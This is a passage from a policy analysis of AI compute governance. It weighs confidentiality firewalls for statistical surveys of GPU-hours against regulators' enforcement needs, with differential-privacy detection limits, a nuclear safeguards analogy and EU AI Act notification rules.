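In October 1962, the U.S. Congress made companies' retained copies of census reports immune from legal process and barred their use as evidence without the company's consent. The law did not protect the facts in those reports, a limit the Bureau of the Budget had insisted on so that investigators could still demand a company's ordinary records.

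The 1962 law would stop a regulator from demanding P's copy of a Census Bureau form on compute use, but not from demanding P's invoices to A. CIPSEA's confidentiality provisions do not similarly protect retained copies, so if EIA collected the data, a regulator might try the FTC's approach again. Congress could close this gap with one sentence, or EIA could adopt the FTC's suggestion and keep the only copies.

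### A firewall inside the FTC

In the 1970s, the FTC ran a statistical survey called the Line of Business program, which required several hundred of the largest US manufacturers to report sales, costs and profits separately for each type of product they made. The FTC wanted to study competition in particular industries, which was difficult when a conglomerate published only one set of accounts. Many companies fought the orders in court, but a federal appeals court upheld the program in 1978 and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

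The companies had reason to worry because the agency compiling the statistics could also sue them. Congress responded in 1980 by limiting the data to statistical purposes, allowing only designated sworn staff to see individual reports, and prohibiting the FTC from giving identifiable data to any other federal agency. FTC lawyers who wanted similar information for a case had to obtain it through their usual legal powers.

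A compute regulator could copy this arrangement if Congress did not want to involve a second agency. It would be easier to set up but harder to trust, because the statisticians and investigators would report to the same leaders. The FTC collected the data only for 1974 through 1977, which suggests that winning in court is not enough to keep an unpopular survey going.

### The 1991 opinion on energy data

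EIA began with much weaker protection. Congress created it in 1977, and it soon ordered 27 energy companies to file detailed financial reports. Eight of them sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware and lost (*Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*, 1979). The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal (*Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*, 1981). Justice Powell dissented, pointing out that the companies had to answer 7,200 individual requests for information and that the Department of Energy passed their answers to antitrust enforcers who asked.

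After oil prices rose in 1989 and 1990, the Justice Department investigated alleged price-fixing and asked EIA for individual companies' data. Anderson and Seltzer report that EIA refused and that Justice closed the investigation without the data. But on March 20, 1991, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the law required EIA to provide company data to any federal agency that requested them for official use. EIA later told its survey respondents that such use could include law enforcement.

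The older energy laws were partly to blame. According to *Extending the Coverage of Energy Statistical Programs under the Federal Statistical Confidentiality* (1997), a notice from the White House Office of Management and Budget, many EIA surveys began as support for regulating energy companies. They continued as statistical surveys after the regulation ended, but the laws behind them had not been updated to match.

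CIPSEA solved this problem by naming the energy laws in question. If EIA collects data under a pledge of confidentiality and designates them for statistical use only, those laws no longer allow it to disclose the data in identifiable form for other purposes. But EIA has to make that choice for each survey. It used the pledge for 11 surveys in 2018, according to its *Annual Report on Implementation of CIPSEA* (2019). The proposed data-center survey, Form EIA-872, would come under CIPSEA. If EIA also adds computing sites to Form 861, companies should check whether that form carries the same pledge.

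### Pressure on data separation since 2025

The Trump administration has pushed agencies to share more of their data. Executive Order 14243, issued in March 2025, told agency heads to give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records, and to remove internal rules that kept agencies from sharing them. Its stated aim was to find waste, fraud and abuse. In June 2025, the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency see Social Security records while a lawsuit over that access continued.

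Tax records put legal confidentiality to a more serious test. In April 2025, the Treasury agreed to use tax information to help immigration authorities find people. Tax returns are confidential, but the law has an exception for certain criminal investigations. Immigration authorities requested information on 1.28 million people, and the Internal Revenue Service supplied roughly 47,000 addresses that summer. In November, a federal judge paused the sharing.

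None of these records were collected under CIPSEA, and the executive order applies only as far as the law allows, so an explicit ban on nonstatistical use should still apply. But the order shows how quickly a president can remove protections that exist only in an agency's own rules, and the tax case shows how officials can try to apply an exception written for individual investigations to more than a million people.

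### Honest answers and hidden dangers

Supporters of the firewall argue that it leads companies to give better answers. Bockrath and Yorgason make this case for the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), saying that companies hesitate less to respond accurately, or at all, if they do not fear regulation or enforcement. This is plausible, but it is an agency's account of its own experience and does not measure how much accuracy improves.

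Commerce's 1962 letter gives a more specific reason. Companies' accounts often do not match the categories on a census form, so companies send estimates and preliminary figures, which junior staff can file without asking the company's lawyers. If investigators could use the figures, lawyers would want to review every form, which would delay the statistics.

The same would probably be true of compute. P can copy its total GPU-hours from its billing records, and an auditor can check that figure, so the agency doesn't have to rely much on P's goodwill. But P can only estimate how many of those hours went to training. If a regulator could treat a wrong estimate as a false statement about A, P might refuse to estimate or give whichever answer seemed legally safest. The firewall is therefore most useful for the figures that are hardest to audit.

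The drawback is that the agency may have information the regulator needs but be unable to share it. In the earlier example, in which F replaced C among the largest customers and the national figures stayed the same, the statisticians would notice the change. They could publish how many customers had newly crossed 100 million GPU-hours, if nobody could identify a customer from that number, but an employee who told the regulator about F could go to prison.

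The risk of keeping evidence of a threat from enforcers depends on what the agency collects. GPU-hours show that a company can train a large model, but not whether the model is dangerous, so the statisticians would rarely hold the only evidence of a threat. If the survey also asked for safety test results, they might learn that a model could help someone make a biological weapon and be barred from telling enforcers. A survey whose answers are kept from enforcers should therefore not ask for those results.

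### A narrow emergency exception

Congress could allow the agency to release a company's figures in an emergency. It made a similar exception for education statistics in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which lets the attorney general ask a court for identifiable records held by the National Center for Education Statistics if they are relevant to a terrorism investigation. The center still runs its surveys, so an exception does not necessarily destroy a statistical program. But every large AI developer would expect an emergency exception to be used on its own figures, which few schools expect of the terrorism exception.

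The wording of an exception would make a large difference. The 1942 act required only a letter from the head of an agency and a connection to the war. A safer exception would require a judge's order naming one company and describing an imminent threat to life. It would also forbid any use of the figures in tax, antitrust or licensing cases and require the statistical agency to publish how often it had released data. A company that trusted these limits would have little reason to change its answers.

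Even so, the exception would add little. A regulator that already suspected F could demand F's invoices from P, because a firewall protects the statistical report and not the underlying records. The exception would mainly help a regulator that did not know whom to suspect, but officials would then have to search every customer's figures, which is the use companies fear most.

Congress would do better to omit an emergency exception from the firewall and require a separate notice for very large training runs. CIPSEA already requires statistical agencies to keep data collected for nonstatistical purposes clearly apart, and to warn the public before collecting them. Companies would know which form the regulator could read. They would have to report some facts twice, but so few companies would be above the threshold that the extra work would be small.

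### Which agency could collect the data

EIA is probably the best candidate. It is already planning a national data-center survey, and the Commerce Department's ban on noise does not apply to it. *The U.S. Energy Information Administration*, by Lawson, Holt and Ratner, explains that EIA's administrator can collect and analyze data without approval from other Energy Department officials. EIA can also compel energy companies to respond. But a cloud provider is not obviously an energy company, and GPU-hours do not measure energy. EIA could argue that GPU-hours help explain electricity demand, but Congress should give it explicit authority so that the survey can survive a lawsuit.

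The Census Bureau has long experience of surveying businesses, and its confidentiality law is stronger because, since 1962, it has protected the copies of reports that companies keep. Its main disadvantage is the ban on noise, which would make provider totals harder to publish. Some companies might also be uneasy about sending figures to a bureau within the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls on AI chips, even though Title 13 forbids using the figures for that purpose.

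BEA would be a good choice to measure the foreign share of compute use. It already surveys companies that sell services abroad, and the law allows the survey data to be used only for statistical or analytical purposes within the government. BEA treats even the fact that a company filed a survey as confidential. However, those surveys cover international business, so they would miss most compute use by American customers, and the ban on adding noise applies to BEA too.

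The Bureau of Industry and Security knows the most about AI chips, but it should not run the survey because it investigates and penalizes companies. A pledge from its staff not to use the figures for enforcement would be hard to believe. The bureau could help define a GPU-hour and a large training run, then receive the same protected tables as everyone else.

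## Where aggregates stop supporting enforcement

A regulator that receives only protected tables can still do part of its job, such as deciding where to set a compute threshold or noticing when total use jumps. But it cannot inspect or fine a company without knowing which one. The table shows the least revealing information sufficient for each of six tasks.

| Task | What the regulator needs | Why |
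|---|---|---|
| Set or revise a threshold | Noisy counts of training runs by size | An error of one or two runs rarely changes the choice |
| Notice an unexpected rise | A noisy national total | A doubling is still visible through 10% noise |
| Compare reported use with installed chips | A total for each provider, preferably exact | A gap at one provider is easy to miss in a national total |
| Choose a firm to inspect | A list of names | A total points to no firm in particular |
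| Prove a breach | Named records of the training run | The law applies to what one company did |
| Impose a remedy | The same records, and the customer's account | A fine or suspension has to reach the right company |

### Thresholds and sudden rises

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a report commissioned by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They thought the EU AI Act's current threshold of 10^25 operations would cover too many models and suggested raising it to 10^26, with a review twice a year.

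Noisy counts would be accurate enough for such a review. A regulator could sort runs into three bands: 10^25 to 10^26 operations, 10^26 to 10^27, and above 10^27. Each run falls into only one band, so protecting each run at ε = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to each count. The number of runs above 10^26 is the sum of two bands, so its error would be about 2. If the true number were 15, the regulator could still tell whether a 10^26 threshold covered roughly as many models as it wanted. Erben and colleagues also want the reviews to consider what those models can do, and the regulator would need other evidence for that.

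A noisy quarterly total can show a sudden rise in compute use, but the rise is not evidence that anyone broke a rule. Use might double because a new data center opened or a chatbot became popular.

### Comparing reported use with installed chips

A regulator can check a provider's reported GPU-hours against the most its chips could have supplied. In the earlier example, Q's 175,000 chips could supply 382 million GPU-hours a quarter, and Q reported 346 million, or 91%. Idle time and repairs could easily explain the rest. If Q left out customer D, it would report only 266 million, or 70%, and the regulator would have good reason to ask about the other 116 million.

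Square-root noise of 19 million in Q's total would not hide a gap that large, but the gap would be much harder to see in a national total. If P and R also sold 91% of their capacity, leaving out D would lower the national figure from 91% to 83%, a drop that an ordinary dip in demand could also explain.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a more demanding check, which compares the hours a company's chips were active with the hours its declared work should have taken:

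GPU-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Suppose customer C declares one run of 10^26 operations on H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour. The run would take 56 million of C's 150 million GPU-hours at 50% utilization, or 93 million at 30%. That leaves between 57 and 94 million hours that C has to account for, which it may have used for experiments or for serving its models.

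Baker and colleagues note that utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. They suggest that inspectors assume a high figure, so that no large block of computing goes unexplained, but acknowledge that honest companies with inefficient software might then fail the check. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations for which the chips actually did 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector's count could therefore be 50% higher than the company's even if both were correct.

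### How noise limits detection

Suppose a law requires developers to notify the regulator of every run above 10^26 operations. The regulator has received two notifications for the quarter, but providers' records show three such runs. If the providers classified the jobs correctly, an exact count would reveal that a notification was missing, though not whose. With a noisy count, the regulator usually couldn't tell that one was missing.

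The limit follows directly from the definition of differential privacy. The regulator can choose any rule for raising an alarm, such as "the published count is above 4". Let α be the probability of an alarm when only the two notified runs took place. Adding one run can raise the probability of any set of published results by a factor of at most e^ε, so

Pr[alarm with three runs] ≤ e^ε × α

If the regulator accepts false alarms 5% of the time and ε = 1, it will detect the third run at most 5% × 2.72, or about 14%, of the time. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, give a second limit, which comes from applying the same definition to the probability of no alarm:

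Pr[alarm with three runs] ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − α)

The detection rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two.

| ε | Highest detection rate with 5% false alarms | Highest detection rate with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 14% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 37% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 95% | 20% |
| 5 | 99% | 99% |

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that some methods keep detection below these limits. Laplace noise at ε = 1 reaches the 14% limit exactly. The published count exceeds 4.3 about 5% of the time when there are two runs and about 14% of the time when there are three.

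Most alarms would also be false. If one quarter in 20 contained an unnotified run, an alarm would raise the estimated probability of a run from 5% to only about 12.5%, so about seven in eight alarms would be false. The regulator could catch more runs by accepting more false alarms, but even with false alarms in one out of five quarters without an unnotified run, it would detect only about 54% of unnotified runs.

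The definition of differential privacy does not distinguish between lawful and unlawful runs, so the guarantee that protects a lawful customer also hides an unlawful one. The guarantee limits every possible statistical test, so a better test cannot get around it. *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019) credits the interpretation of the guarantee as a limit on tests to Wasserman and Zhou (2010).

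Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015), in *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, tried to avoid the problem by giving the guarantee only to a protected group, not to the people an investigator is looking for. Their algorithms search a social network and add noise when deciding whom to investigate next. But the investigator still needs a costly way to find out which group someone belongs to, such as surveillance or a background check. For compute, that would probably mean opening a customer's records, so the method could reduce how many customers a regulator examined but not replace the examination.

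### When the limit is weaker

The limit is much weaker if the protected unit is smaller than the violation. Suppose the agency protects each run at ε = 1, and a developer fails to notify the regulator of several runs in the same quarter. With Laplace noise and 5% false alarms, the regulator would detect two unnotified runs 37% of the time, three 75% of the time and five 97% of the time. If the agency instead protected the whole customer at ε = 1, and the customer had not notified the regulator of any of its runs, the chance of detection would be at most 14%, as before, no matter how many runs there were.

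It is also weaker if large customers get less protection. The splitting method described earlier leaves A with ε = 40 and adds only about 14 million GPU-hours of noise to the national total, far too little to hide a run of 100 million. This helps enforce a law about large runs, but competitors could use the same total to look for A's lawful large runs.

Even with little noise, the regulator has to know what the total would have been without the run. Notifications provide that baseline for a count of runs, but not for GPU-hours, which also include experiments and inference. If the regulator can forecast the lawful total only to within about 10%, or 100 million GPU-hours, it would detect an extra run of 100 million GPU-hours from an exact total just 26% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. Adding the 14 million GPU-hours of noise would hardly change that figure, so ordinary changes in demand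 could hide a run better than the noise does.

A published ε can also be misleading about detection. Terada and colleagues calculate that the 2020 census redistricting guarantee, reported as ε = 19.61, limits a test with 5% false alarms about as much as ε = 2.94 would, so the test could still be right about 95% of the time. With 1% false alarms, the equivalent is ε = 4.25, which caps the detection rate at 70%. An agency publishing compute statistics should give the regulator detection rates along with ε.

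### Nuclear material accounting

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with totals that are too uncertain to prove a violation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For each area of a nuclear site, it compares what the records imply should be there with what is actually there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

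For countable items such as sealed fuel rods, the difference between the records and the measured stock should be zero, and inspectors investigate if it isn't. For powders and liquids, measurement errors make some difference normal. At a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects these errors to have a standard deviation of about 1% of the material handled. If the plant handles 800 kilograms between stock checks, that is about 8 kilograms, the amount the IAEA treats as enough that a country might be able to make a bomb.

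The IAEA generally keeps false alarms to around 1%. At that rate, a loss of 8 kilograms would be detected from the plant's accounts only about 9% of the time. At a plant handling ten times as much, the figure would be about 1.3%, barely above the false alarm rate. The IAEA therefore supplements the accounts with seals, cameras and inspections.

North Korea's case shows that an accounting discrepancy can start an investigation without settling it. IAEA's *INFCIRC/419* (1993) reports that the country said it had separated plutonium from used fuel in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors could not reconcile this with their findings, and the inconsistencies were apparent by July 1992. According to IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), the agency's analysis suggested that there was undeclared plutonium, so it asked for more information and access to two sites that seemed to be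 connected with waste storage. North Korea refused, and in February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. After North Korea refused that too, the agency's board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council. The agency was never able to verify that North Korea's original declaration was complete.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar combination for AI, with customer checks at cloud providers, tamper-resistant monitoring of chips and physical audits of data centers. Chips are easy to treat like fuel rods because an inspector can count them. GPU-hours fit the comparison less well, because an hour when a chip sat idle leaves nothing for an inspector to find, whereas missing plutonium still exists somewhere.

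*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also notes that chips are harder to detect at borders than radioactive material, and that once a developer releases a model's weights, others can use the model without the computing power needed to train it. But some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, which gives regulators a convenient place to start counting chips.

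The most important difference for this debate is that the IAEA's accounts identify individual sites, so inspectors know where a discrepancy is and whom to ask about it. A national compute total is like a figure for all the missing plutonium in the world, from which inspectors could learn that they had a problem but not where to go.

### Choosing whom to inspect

A regulator with a list of names but no figures could choose companies at random. The IAEA has a formula for the number of items to check:

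n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

The Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to exceed its 2024 reporting thresholds. If one of the 15 had broken the rules, a regulator that wanted a 95% chance of including it would need 15 × 0.95 = 14.25 inspections, which rounds up to all 15. Inspecting every company would be impossible if there were thousands, but with so few, the regulator needs a list of the companies and not figures that show which one looks most suspicious.

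### What evidence about one company looks like

The EU's notification duty, described earlier, produces a record of the kind an inspector can use, because the developer must send the Commission evidence as well as its name. Erben and colleagues recommend that the evidence include:

- the number and type of chips, and their expected utilization
- the shortest and longest planned duration of the run
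- the model's design and the amount of training data
- the method and assumptions behind the compute estimate.

They favor notification shortly before the main training run, once the developer has committed the chips. By then the developer can estimate the compute with confidence but has not yet used most of it. They also want reports when training ends and when the model is finished.

The regulator can use these details to estimate training compute in two ways. Suppose a developer plans to use 16,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilization, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. If the model has 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in it) and will train on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words), the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 3 × 10^25, which is close to the first estimate.

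Erben and colleagues accept that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This check is therefore too rough to settle whether a run declared at 0.8 × 10^25 was above the threshold. It also relies entirely on the developer's own figures. Cloud providers' records would be better evidence, but Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission obtain them, and about 75% of data centers are outside Europe. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their providers for records that prove compliance.

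*AI Act Documents* shows that if the Commission learns of an unreported model with systemic risk (the act's term for risks of large-scale harm), it can designate the model without waiting for a notification. On August 2, 2026, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, who can name a company and describe what it did.

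The European Commission's *Article 52* page says the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. Such a list is almost the reverse of an aggregate table, because it identifies the covered models without necessarily showing how much compute each one used.

### From an anomaly to a provider's records

A regulator could combine the two approaches by starting with a count and asking for names only when something doesn't fit. Baker and colleagues describe a similar escalation for ambiguous findings, from requests for clarification to a focused investigation and then to more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that a company switch off some of its chips during the investigation, though this would be very expensive for the company. For compute, the steps could be as follows:

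1. Each quarter, providers send the regulator an exact count of customers above 100 million GPU-hours, and the regulator compares it with the notifications it has received.
2. If the count is higher, the regulator asks developers and providers for an explanation. A customer may have used the hours to run a finished model, for example.
3. If the difference remains, the regulator gives providers the list of developers that have notified it. Providers then name any customer above 100 million GPU-hours that is not on the list.
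4. The regulator demands the records of that customer's computing, such as its invoices and the size of the clusters it rented.

Suppose A and B had notified the regulator of their runs in the invented quarter, but C had not. The regulator would learn C's name, but nothing new about A or B and nothing about the seven smaller customers. Providers would see which developers had filed notifications, unless they used the private matching described earlier.

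The count in step 1 has to be exact. With noise at ε = 1 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the regulator would miss at least 86% of single unnotified runs and open at least one mistaken inquiry in about 19% of years when everyone complied. The public could still receive a noisy count.

The exact count should also come from a separate compliance report, since the ban on using statistical data against companies would probably apply to a count taken from the statistics. A regulator that already knew about A and B could practically identify C from a count of three.

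The law would have to specify what triggers the later steps. In the United States, a warrant normally requires probable cause tied to a particular person or place, which an unexplained count probably wouldn't provide. A subpoena, or a demand authorized by the new law, would fit better. To prevent open-ended searches, Congress could limit the demand to customers above the threshold in the quarter with the discrepancy, and require the regulator to report how often it used the power and how often it found a violation.

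Providers would also have to keep their records long enough. Suppose a customer closes its account in the first week of a quarter and the regulator receives the count six weeks after the quarter ends. About 19 weeks would have passed by then, so the 90-day limit BSA wanted for identifying information would have expired. The two years Commerce proposed would leave plenty of time.

Because of that delay, a 90-day training run could also be over before anyone noticed a missing notification. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers notify the regulator before a run starts. A quarterly count could help catch developers that did not, but usually only in time to examine the finished model, perhaps before its release.
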